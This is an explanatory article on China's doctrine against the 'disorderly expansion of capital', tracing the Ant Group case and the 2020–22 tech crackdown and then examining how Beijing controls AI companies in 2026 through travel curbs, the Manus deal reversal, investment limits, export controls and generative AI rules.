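# China's doctrine against the "disorderly expansion of capital" and state control over AI companies

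## What the doctrine says and how it was applied from 2020 to 2022

"Disorderly expansion of capital" (资本无序扩张) is the Chinese Communist Party's term for investment and corporate growth that it believes escapes regulation, distorts competition or departs from national goals. The party's leaders made preventing it a national priority in December 2020. Officials then used the phrase to explain the tech crackdown, in which Chinese technology companies faced investigations, fines, new rules and halted listings from late 2020 to 2022. The best-known case is Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. The Shanghai Stock Exchange stopped Ant's share offering two days before trading was due to begin.

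People who study China's AI companies often cite the Ant case because it is the most dramatic recent example of Beijing curbing a private technology company at the height of its success. They reason that if it could happen to Ant, it could happen to a company that built very powerful AI. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what happened in 2020, and in what order. The doctrine and the Ant case have separate origins. Regulators moved against Ant over its lending, and the party's leaders announced the doctrine more than five weeks later.

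### Ant's share offering and the phrase that came after it

Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba and Ant, spoke at the Bund Finance Summit in Shanghai on 24 October 2020, the day after Ant set its share price. Ma (2020) compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses, to a "seniors club" that treats the ailments of old financial systems. He argued that China, by contrast, hardly had a financial system at all. He accused banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral, and he wanted lending based on big data instead, which was Ant's business. He also thought regulators were good at forbidding things but poor at monitoring how they developed.

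Nine days later, on Monday 2 November, the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma to a joint meeting. They warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and leverage as a bank, Fortune (2020) reported. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended its part of the $35 billion offering, which would have been the largest in history. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) stated that regulators had called in Ant's controller and top executives and that the rules for financial technology were changing, so Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing. The decision cited two articles of the exchange's listing rules and did not mention monopoly or the expansion of capital. On 5 November Ant and its underwriters called off the offering and arranged refunds. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension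 of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) described this as their own decision.

The phrase entered national policy the following month. On 11 December the Politburo, the party's body of about two dozen top leaders, promised stronger action against monopolies and "disorderly capital expansion", as translated in Caixin's *China’s Politburo Vows to Strengthen Anti-Monopoly Efforts* (2020). The Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting where the leadership sets the next year's economic priorities, took place on 16–18 December (Mizuho Bank, *2021年の中国の経済政策方針*). The conference made the issue one of eight key tasks for 2021, a rank it had never had before, according to Lu and Zhou's *防止资本无序扩张* (2020).

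Observers at the time treated the wording as new. South China Morning Post's *China targets monopolies in warning to keep big capital in check* (2020) reported that the Politburo had never before singled out the "expansion of capital", and China Policy's *Politburo* (2020) listed the phrase among several expressions coined at the meeting. Some ministry or official scholar may have used the words earlier, but neither publication cited an example. Leaders adopted the slogan after the suspension, and it justified the act in retrospect, but by January 2021 the state broadcaster CGTN (2021) was presenting the talks with Ant as a product of the new policy.

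Regulators had raised objections before Ma's speech, which suggests that they did not invent them to punish it. The People's Bank of China (2020) had approved rules for financial holding companies in July and issued them on 11 September, and they took effect on 1 November, the day before Ma's summons. The banking regulator had also acted in September against "joint lending", in which banks and online companies pool money for loans. Caixin's *China’s Banking Regulator Cracks Down on Fintech-Fueled Joint Lending* (2020) put that market at 2 trillion yuan. Also that September, Fan Yifei, a deputy governor of the central bank, complained that some internet companies nested payments and credit inside one another until supervisors could no longer see how the business worked.

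The policy was therefore well under way before Ma's speech. That does not explain the timing, since the authorities let Ant's offering get as far as pricing before they stopped it. The speech probably affected when and how harshly they acted much more than what they wanted from Ant.

### The financial case against Ant

Ant used data about the more than one billion users of its payment app, Alipay, to judge who could repay a loan. It found the borrower and set up the loan, and a partner bank usually supplied the money. Ant charged the bank a fee that rose with the amount of credit outstanding. These fees were Ant's largest source of revenue, at 39.4 percent in the first half of 2020, according to The Standard's *Focus on lending*.

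According to Ant Group's prospectus, which opens with the *Letter from Chairman*, Ant had arranged 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer credit and 0.4 trillion yuan of small-business credit as of 30 June 2020. Partner institutions and investors in securities backed by the loans held about 98 percent of the total, and Ant's own licensed lenders held the rest.

On 2 November, the day of Ma's summons, the banking regulator and the central bank published draft rules on online lending by microloan companies, the type of licence that Ant used. A microloan company would have to put up at least 30 percent of every loan it made jointly with a bank, as Jiang (2020), in *Online small lending to face scrutiny*, reported. Applied to Ant's consumer loans, the arithmetic is simple:

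- At a 2 percent share, Ant had about 34 billion yuan of its own money in 1.7 trillion yuan of loans. (The prospectus gives the 2 percent for consumer and business credit together, so this assumes that the share was the same for both.)
- At a 30 percent share, it would have needed up to 510 billion yuan, fifteen times as much.

The second figure is an upper limit because the 30 percent clause covered only joint loans. It did not apply to loans that a bank funded entirely by itself, or to loans that Ant made alone and then sold to investors. But the draft also restricted loans of the latter kind. *七“严”绝“剧* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, reports that a microloan company could borrow no more than its own net assets from banks and shareholders, and no more than four times its net assets through bonds and loan-backed securities. The regulator had already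 imposed these caps in September. One yuan of the company's own capital could therefore support at most five borrowed yuan, or six yuan of lending. To carry 510 billion yuan of loans, Ant's microloan companies would have needed about 85 billion yuan of capital, more than four times the whole group's profit for 2019.

Ant could have found that money, since the offering alone would have brought in roughly 230 billion yuan. But it could not have kept the business that investors thought they were buying, which collected fees on 2.1 trillion yuan of credit with almost none of Ant's own capital at risk.

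The draft also capped an individual's online borrowing at 300,000 yuan or a third of average annual income over three years, whichever was lower. Someone with the average disposable income for 2019, which Wan and colleagues give as 30,733 yuan, could have borrowed about 10,000 yuan.

The regulators were worried about moral hazard, the tendency of a company to take more risk when somebody else bears the loss. Shi, writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, thinks this feature of the loan model is what "brought the hammer down". Ant stated in its prospectus that the partner banks underwrote each loan independently. If the banks checked the loans properly, Ant would not need to share the losses, but the banking regulator later reported that some banks managed credit risk poorly in this business.

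A legal database lists the draft *Interim Measures for the Administration of Online Microfinance Business* (China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission and People's Bank of China, 2020) as not yet in force. But in February 2021 the regulator applied the same 30 percent minimum through a notice to commercial banks. Under the notice, described in *互联网贷款监管加码,将结清跨地经营存量,严禁关键环节外包* (Tan, 2021), a bank could join an online loan only if its partner supplied at least 30 percent of the money. The notice also limited a bank's lending with any single partner to a quarter of the bank's core capital. Because these rules bound every commercial bank in the country, regulators probably wanted more than a pretext for stopping one share sale.

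### The crackdown

Han Wenxiu, a deputy director of the party's central office for financial and economic affairs, gave the official explanation on 19 December 2020, the day after the conference closed. According to Lu and Zhou, Han credited platform companies (companies such as Alibaba and Tencent that run online services linking many users and sellers) with serving consumers well. Han then listed the problems: winner-takes-all markets, price discrimination, leaks of personal data, mounting financial risk, and regulation that lagged behind or did not exist. China Daily's *Monopoly in government's crosshair now* (2020), a commentary reprinted from a business newspaper, said the party did not oppose the normal development of capital, a reassurance that accompanied the phrase "disorderly expansion of capital" from then on.

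Penalties had begun before the conference. On 14 December the market regulator fined Alibaba and a Tencent subsidiary 500,000 yuan each, then the legal maximum, for failing to report acquisitions. These sums were trivial for such large companies. On 24 December the regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba, and on 10 April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 domestic sales, for making merchants sell only on its platforms.

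The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, announced a security review, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. The next month, the CAC fined it 8.0 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for breaking data and network security laws.

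Private tutoring companies fared worst. On 24 July 2021 the party leadership and the government jointly ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profit organisations and barred them from raising money on the stock market. The order took away their main business, while Alibaba and Didi continued operating after paying large fines.

Ant's case continued after the crackdown ended. The company applied in April 2021 to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 a change in shareholders' voting rights cut Ma's share of the votes from over 50 percent to about 6 percent, which ended Ma's control. Regulators ended the case in July 2023 with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan (about $985 million) for failings in consumer protection, corporate governance and controls on money laundering. Ant survived but scaled back its ambitions, and the state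 did not nationalise it. The state took golden shares, which are holdings of about 1 percent that carry special rights, in some other technology groups.

The legal grounds for these cases differed. One regulator applied competition law to Alibaba and another applied data law to Didi, while the tutoring order came under education policy and the Ant case under financial supervision. Nobody was fined for the disorderly expansion of capital as such. The leadership used the phrase to tell officials and the public what the separate actions were for, and to assure ministries that it would back them if they were severe.

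### What makes expansion "disorderly"

The slogan of December 2020 came without a working definition. *Disorderly Expansion of Capital*, a March 2022 article by Jiang Zhaohui and Zheng Liansheng, is the most detailed attempt at one. The article comes from the Development Research Center of the State Council, the Chinese cabinet's think tank. It is not binding, but it shows how people close to the government understood the term.

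Jiang Zhaohui and Zheng argue that expansion is usually reasonable, as when a carmaker buys a steel supplier or sets up a finance company to help customers pay. In their view, it gradually becomes disorderly when companies depart from national policy goals or "basic value principles", deliberately raise the barriers their competitors face, or expand in order to evade regulation or exploit gaps in it. They consider it worst when companies move into unrelated industries or collect financial licences.

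The five forms they describe are mostly financial:

- Irregular fundraising, such as declaring capital that nobody has paid in, or quietly withdrawing it afterwards.
- Growth on excessive debt, or through the sale of shares at inflated prices.
- Chains of deals between related companies, nested like dolls so that no single regulator sees the whole.
- Alliances with foreign capital, some of which is Chinese money that has gone abroad and come back.
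- Exits at prices far from fair value.

Jiang Zhaohui and Zheng see several dangers in these forms of expansion. Indebted companies become fragile, and hidden links between them can spread one failure through the financial system. Regulation becomes less effective. Large platforms grow into monopolies, and powerful incumbents may shelve inventions that threaten them. Jiang and Zheng also think that China was wasting a great deal of capital. By their figures, the investment needed for each extra unit of output had risen from about 3.5 units to nearly 7 in the decade before they wrote.

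Jiang Zhaohui and Zheng acknowledge that many state-owned enterprises and financial institutions took part in disorderly expansion, though large and medium-sized private companies were the most prominent offenders. They also acknowledge that enforcement was improvised. Regulators took few targeted measures before the last quarter of 2020, and then many agencies rushed out rules that the article describes as "temporary" and "emergency" in character. Some supervisors had earlier ignored the problem or even contributed to it. Jiang and Zheng propose publishing clear standards for orderly expansion, treating state, private and foreign companies alike, and ending regulation by campaign.

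An auditor could check whether a company had dodged a capital rule, and Ant's lending fits that test fairly well. But only the leadership can settle whether a company has departed from national policy goals, because the goals can change from year to year. This second test makes the doctrine elastic. The goals were already visible in 2020, and they concerned what a company spent its money on more than its size. Tang Jianwei, a bank economist whom Lu and Zhou quoted, complained that big internet companies fought over user traffic when they should have been paying for basic science, while China still depended on foreigners for critical technologies.

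### "Traffic lights", and the phrase's retreat

Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, set out the theory behind the doctrine in a speech to the Central Economic Work Conference on 8 December 2021. Xi (2022), in *The Correct Understanding of Major Theoretical and Practical Problems of China’s Development*, argues that Marx and Engels left the question of capital under socialism unresolved because they did not foresee a socialist market economy, and that the Soviet Union had almost no private capital to manage. China does have private capital, and all capital is driven by profit. Xi attributed the disorder of recent years to poor understanding and absent supervision, in effect admitting that the state had been slow to act. The task was to restrain "capital predators" while still using capital as a factor of production, which an economy needs just as it needs land or labour.

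Xi compared this to setting up traffic lights for capital. The rules would determine where capital may and may not go, and would apply to all of it, as traffic lights apply to every vehicle on the road. Xi added that curbing disorderly expansion did not mean doing without capital, a point that the party's newspaper, People's Daily (2022), repeated in February. The conference's public summary, Xinhua's *Central Economic Work Conference Held* (2021), was already a little softer than the speech. Its passage on capital includes the traffic lights and a warning against capital "growing wildly", but not the words "disorderly expansion". Those words did not appear publicly in Xi's own text until a party journal printed it in May 2022.

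On 29 April 2022 the Politburo held a study session on capital. Xi (2022), in *Guide and Regulate the Capital Market*, called capital "a key factor of production" and asked officials to invigorate all types of capital, including private capital. Xi also warned that unregulated capital "will cause immeasurable damage to the economy and society", and promised to punish the corruption behind disorderly expansion. Investors were hoping for a change of course, but Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, saw no real shift since December. It counted 26 mentions of oversight in the official summary and doubted that the session should give capitalists any confidence.

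The doctrine's target changed during 2022. The party's discipline agency repeated the warning at the party congress in October, but China Policy observed in *disorderly expansion of capital* that attention had shifted from entrepreneurs such as Ma to senior party officials. Xi's report to the same congress used a milder formula, also the title of the April session: to regulate and guide the healthy development of capital according to law.

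The Central Economic Work Conference's annual summary had made the phrase famous, but the December 2022 summary did not mention supervising capital or its disorderly expansion, as Pekingnology's *Full text & analysis* (2022) pointed out. Its lines on platform companies did not mention antitrust either. Growth was weak and confidence was low, and the leadership now promised to support those companies "in leading development, job creation and international competition". The summary also named artificial intelligence among the technologies whose development China should speed up. Nobody repudiated the doctrine. Xi's April speech went into the fourth volume of his collected works, and China Daily posted an English version in July 2023, the month of Ant's fine. But the party had stopped using the phrase to state what it wanted from technology companies in the coming year, a use that began in December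 2020 and ended at some point in 2022.

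## The view that the party will not let a private AI company become a rival power

Some analysts still conclude from the Ant case that the party will not let a private AI company become strong enough to refuse its orders.

Dan Wang and Julian Gewirtz (2026) state this view most bluntly, in an opinion essay published in June. Wang writes about China's technology industry, and Gewirtz is a historian who worked on China policy in the Biden administration. They think the contest between governments and ambitious AI companies is becoming more acute than the one between the United States and China. They write that in China "no one questions who will ultimately win" the contest with companies. The same month, the technology investor Kevin Xu wrote in Interconnect's *The Great American Tech “Crackdown” Is Looking Like China’s* that the crackdown produced founders and investors who will not make a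 big move unless they are sure the government approves.

Neither essay uses the phrase "disorderly expansion of capital". Both rely on the example of Jack Ma and Ant. *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (Johnson, 2023), a report for the Hoover Institution, quotes the phrase but covers private companies in general, not AI developers in particular.

### The argument

Together, these writers' claims support an argument with three steps:

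1. The party stopped Ant when a private company had gained leverage over finance and its founder had publicly challenged the regulators.
2. Advanced AI would give a company more leverage than Ant ever had.
3. The party will therefore act before an AI company is able to resist it.

Johnson gives the best support for the first step. Johnson writes that each crackdown had its own "surface logic", but that in every case the party was reasserting its authority over areas where private business had grown quickly or threatened Xi's plans. Johnson describes the targets as independent concentrations of money and power outside Xi's immediate circle. That goes well beyond the regulators' stated objections to Ant, which were about loans and capital, but both accounts can be true. A company that arranges loans on Ant's scale while others bear the losses is both a financial hazard and a company the state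 cannot let fail. Johnson adds that an antitrust inquiry into Alibaba had reportedly begun by July 2020, three months before the speech in which Ma insulted officials. If so, they were already worried about the group's power.

The second step is more of a guess. Wang and Gewirtz point to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is extremely good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said companies using it called it a "superweapon". Ant's power depended on licences and other people's money, and regulators could take away both. They would find it harder to take power away from a company whose model could break into the software that banks and ministries use.

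Chinese officials take this capability seriously. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, they are deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. But none of the officials in the report worried that a Chinese company would use such a model against the party. A Chinese developer would also need chips, electricity and data centres, most of them within the state's reach.

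On the third step, the Ant case is good evidence that the party can win but rather poor evidence that it acts early, because regulators stopped Ant only at the last moment. Supporters of this view can reply that officials learned from the experience. Wang and Gewirtz note that Beijing has overseen its AI developers for much longer than Washington has. It requires security assessments, tests how models handle politically sensitive subjects, and has blocked companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips. Officials have therefore stepped in much earlier than they did with Ant. But Ant had to publish a prospectus, whereas an AI company can develop a dangerous capability in private within months, and the argument holds only if officials notice in time.

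The party may not have to do much if founders hold themselves back, and Xu's essay supports this view most strongly on that point. Xu writes that private education disappeared overnight and that gaming was "permanently hobbled". People who could not accept the new conditions moved abroad, or stayed in China for its cheap, capable engineers and served only foreign customers. Wang and Gewirtz report that Alibaba's shares lost about two-thirds of their value, that venture capital funding collapsed, and that people at Chinese AI labs complain bitterly about government overreach.

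This deterrence makes the view hard to disprove. If no Chinese AI founder challenges the party in public, the founders may be afraid, or they may have no serious disagreement with it. The private complaints suggest that at least some of them are keeping their objections out of public view.

### The comparison with Anthropic

Wang, Gewirtz and Xu were mainly trying to warn Americans. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos adapted for wider use. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using it with an export control directive. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. Two days before the ban, Amodei had published an essay on AI policy, which Xu likens to Ma's speech in Shanghai. Wang and Gewirtz thought Washington was close to its own "Jack Ma moment".

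In both countries, a well-known executive whose company was planning a share offering told the government how to regulate, and the government acted against the company within days. The timing does not prove in either case that the remarks caused the government's action.

The outcomes were very different. By early July the US government had lifted its controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, though it still limited Mythos to trusted organisations. Ant's offering never went ahead, and Ma lost control of the company. Wang and Gewirtz themselves expected American companies and officials to reach an understanding, and Xu conceded that "things are not that bad yet".

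The comparison also somewhat weakens the argument about China. If a non-communist government turns to emergency controls when a model looks dangerous, then some of what Beijing does to its AI companies may be what most governments would do, and need not come from a special intolerance of private power.

### Golden shares, party committees and travel permits

The party can influence a company from the inside, without a public confrontation. The best-known method is the golden share, a small stake that a state-backed fund buys, often in the subsidiary that holds the company's licences rather than in the parent that foreigners invest in. The terms of the purchase give the fund rights that a stake of that size would not normally carry, typically a board seat and sometimes a veto over certain decisions. The fund's director then sees the company's plans before the company carries them out.

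In April 2021, a company owned by state entities bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. That director cannot win a vote alone, but has influence through a veto, access to information, and the other directors' knowledge of whom their colleague represents. Xu mentions that governments take such stakes, called golden shares, in companies they consider strategic. Neither Xu nor Wang and Gewirtz cite one in an AI start-up, so their case does not depend on golden shares.

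Party committees are more common. The party's charter calls for a party unit in any workplace with at least three party members. In a state-owned enterprise, the committee helps decide major business questions. In a private company, its formal role is smaller. It promotes the party's policies and monitors whether the company obeys the law.

Johnson thinks the committee has far more power than its formal job suggests, because its members answer to the party as well as to their employer. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party's internal investigator, can punish party members, including company executives, for corruption or political disloyalty under the party's own rules. Companies rarely mention these committees to investors, so Johnson had to piece together information about them from public sources. According to the report, nobody can independently verify the accuracy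 of those sources.

Johnson concludes that Chinese companies "are no longer private in any meaningful sense of the word". That seems too strong, because if the party already ran Alibaba and ByteDance from the inside, its ministries would have little need to call them in for talks or to stop their engineers from boarding planes.

Travel limits tightened in stages:

- In 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but did not forbid it. Some engineers had to report their travel plans.
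- By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad at all, according to a Bloomberg report in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026).
- By late September some AI and chip executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, as Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reported from a later Bloomberg story. It was unclear whether this applied to every restricted person's family.

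China has long done this to nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state firms, but extending it to private companies was new. Officials also chose people by how important they considered them to the country, not just by rank or employer. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the government has not published the list or the criteria.

A related State Council regulation on exit bans, dated 31 July and in force since 15 September, covers citizens who break export control or technology trade rules. Under Article 4, in the translation from Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other departments may stop them from leaving if the breach "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The article limits bans for other offences, such as illegal border crossing, to three years, but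 sets no limit for this one. Article 6 lets officials withhold the reasons for a ban, and even its existence, where telling the person might affect national security.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could define the grounds for restricting travel vaguely and adjust them easily. Outsiders will learn how far this power extends only from individual cases. But the risk to founders is already clear, because Ma could spend long periods abroad after the crackdown, while a founder on the 2026 list would have to ask permission first.

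### Manus

In 2026 the Chinese government intervened in who could buy an AI company, who could fund one, and where its technology could go. All of these interventions would be expected if the party wanted to prevent rival powers, since a company that could freely choose its buyers and investors and move abroad would be much harder to control. But the same measures keep American companies away from Chinese AI, so they are not enough to establish which worry came first.

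The most dramatic case is Manus, an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks such as coding or market research). Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces its history. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in April 2022 reportedly built the early version. A Singapore company followed around 2023, and Manus launched in March 2025. That summer the business moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

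China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it would assess whether the deal complied with the country's rules on exports, data, investment and acquisitions. During the inquiry, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, the Financial Times reported. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that studies export controls, points out that the July regulation now gives such bans a clear legal basis.

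On 27 April the NDRC, the state planning agency, announced in one sentence that its office for reviewing foreign investment had decided "to prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and had ordered the parties to revoke the deal (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The NDRC gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law" (Chan, Leung and Chan, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). Zhou thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the 2021 review rules (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

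An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so it is not obvious why China had any say. Chambers reconstructs the legal route roughly as follows:

1. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly". Officials could treat the purchase as an indirect investment in work that had begun in Beijing.
2. The 2021 rules require a security review when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in key technologies.
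3. If the reviewers find a threat to national security, they must prohibit the investment. If the deal has already closed, the parties must restore the previous situation.
4. The decision is final, with no appeal to a court or a higher office.

Chambers attaches some importance to the word "project", which may mean that officials assessed the product, team and technology as a whole, regardless of which company held the shares. That is plausible, but Xinhua's English text uses the word with the acquisition, so it may refer only to the deal. Either way, a founder cannot know in advance how much past connection to China is enough for Beijing to assert authority over a foreign company.

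The parties complied. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 11 June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out. A week later, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that early backers, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that on 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again to comply with "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", and that some of them might lose data.

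Xu calls Manus "Exhibit A" for founders who tried to escape the new conditions. The case shows that moving a company to Singapore does not put it beyond the party's power, but it is much weaker evidence that the party will not let a private AI company become a rival power, because Manus was never close to being one. It had 105 employees in December 2025, and its agent ran on Western companies' models, as Crellin (2026) noted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

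### American money

Three days before the Manus decision, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology companies to reject American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. The companies included the AI start-ups Moonshot and StepFun. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) describes the guidance as part of Beijing's response to Meta's purchase.

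ByteDance's position was slightly different, in that regulators did not want it to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without the regulators' consent. Quartz (2026) wrote that officials had told ByteDance this, but Reuters (2026) corrected its own story to say only that regulators had "decided on" the restriction. The reported aim was to keep American investors from gaining stakes in technology linked to national security. The NDRC did not reply to Reuters, and the guidance is known only from press reports.

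China then issued formal rules on Chinese money and technology leaving the country. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) announced the State Council regulation on 1 June, and it took effect a month later. According to The Straits Times, officials also raised the possibility of new limits on who may fund domestic AI start-ups. Such limits are probably the measure that best fits the rival-power argument, because a founder who cannot freely take American money has to rely more on investors whom Beijing can pressure.

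### Access to Chinese models abroad

Officials raised the funding idea at meetings that the commerce ministry held with Alibaba, ByteDance, the start-up Z.ai and others in June and early July. The meetings were mainly about whether to restrict foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including open ones (which anyone can download) and ones not yet released. One person familiar with the talks said officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Officials had not settled the scope of any restrictions, and it was unclear whether they would impose any.

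On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, to China's list of export-controlled technologies. According to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026), the ministries would ban exports of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents meant for critical settings such as national defence. They might also restrict models with certain capabilities or with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The commerce ministry said the controls would strengthen security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

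The draft is milder than the summer's talks suggested. It does not cover technology that is already public, or access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so foreign customers could still use a controlled model hosted by its developer. The ministry said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and that open-source releases would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

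The controls were still a proposal when public comment closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain overseas transfers since the day the draft appeared. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another AI developer, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. People outside China had been using DeepSeek's models since well before then, so the government was mainly establishing that it should be asked, rather than giving the company access to a foreign market.

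## The view that Beijing steers AI companies because it needs them

Other analysts give more weight to what Beijing gains from its AI companies than to what it fears from them. Private labs build most of China's best models, and the leadership wants those models to grow the economy and compete with the United States. That gives it good reason to direct the labs without breaking or seizing them.

These analysts rely more on the history of AI policy than on the 2020 doctrine. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) mentions Ant's halted offering as one episode of the crackdown but does not use the phrase "disorderly expansion of capital". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, mentions neither the offering nor the phrase in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, 2026).

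### A cycle of loosening and tightening

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They argue that control over AI tightens when China's leaders feel technologically strong, and loosens when they feel behind or the economy falters. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

- **2017 to early 2020.** Leaders thought China was catching up, so they spent heavily on AI and regulated it very little. In 2017 Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups, against 38 percent for American ones.
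- **2020 to late 2022.** These were the years of the tech crackdown. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. Many in the party thought that strict rules would do little harm.
- **Late 2022 to early 2025.** The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly two months after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips, and China suddenly looked behind. Growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent the following June. Regulators became more willing to compromise.
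- **Early 2025 onwards.** DeepSeek's R1 model performed about as well as the best American ones. The leadership regained its confidence in Chinese AI, but the economy stayed weak.

Singer and Sheehan found the last period hard to predict because technological confidence now favoured more control while a weak economy favoured less. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year. They saw some early signs of tightening, mostly around DeepSeek. Officials in its home province reportedly screened investors before they could meet its managers, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports. But in July 2025 Singer and Sheehan declined to predict how far the tightening would go.

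The theory fits the first two periods loosely. Before the pandemic, the economy was growing by about 6.5 percent a year, which should have encouraged control, yet the government regulated lightly because it thought China was behind. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth was only 2.3 percent. In both cases, policy followed the leaders' view of China's technology more closely than it followed the economy. If that view is the stronger influence, the theory should predict tighter control after DeepSeek, not just uncertainty.

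Still, the theory is a useful warning against treating the Ant case as evidence of a fixed attitude. The leaders who stopped Ant's offering thought China could bear the consequences, but two years later they were much less sure.

### The generative AI rules of 2023

The best evidence for this change is what happened to China's first rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated into English. It covered research and development as well as public services. A company would have had to:

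- make sure that everything its model generated was "true and accurate" and reflected "Socialist Core Values";
- guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of its training data;
- accept responsibility as the producer of whatever the model generated;
- collect users' real identities;
- prevent a model from repeating forbidden output, by retraining it or similar means, within three months.

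No developer could have met the first two demands. Language models learn from far more text than anyone can check, and they generate text by predicting likely continuations, which are sometimes false. The fines were small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) where no other law set a penalty. But the CAC could also have suspended a service, and since every company would have been in breach, it could have penalized any of them.

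Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. The search company Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes, according to Singer and Sheehan.

The final rules came out in July and took effect on 15 August. They exempted research and development, along with any application that a company did not offer to the public. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, an analysis by the German think tank MERICS, counts the rules among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, companies now had to take "effective measures" to improve the quality of their training data, but no longer had to guarantee that it was true. The final rules also dropped the three-month deadline. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI,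 but leaves room for innovation* (2023) gives consultation with the industry as a likely explanation for the softer language.

The balance among the agencies also shifted. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies also signed the final version, with the NDRC second on the list. Singer and Sheehan consider this important because the order of signatures partly reflects an agency's influence, and the NDRC's main concern is the economy. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2023) reported in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* that the CAC let eight companies, including Baidu, launch their chatbots within two weeks of the rules taking effect.

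The companies won less than the text suggests. Sheehan explained in an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) that registration with the CAC was supposed to be a simple filing. In practice, officials withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made it more like a licence. The government had dropped a demand that nobody could meet, and in October 2023 a standards body proposed specific tests that officials could check. Less than 4 percent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to politically sensitive prompts had to be acceptable.

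Most serious developers seem able to pass the filing process. Singer and Sheehan count 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and according to Lawfare, the total had reached more than 700 models by the end of 2025.

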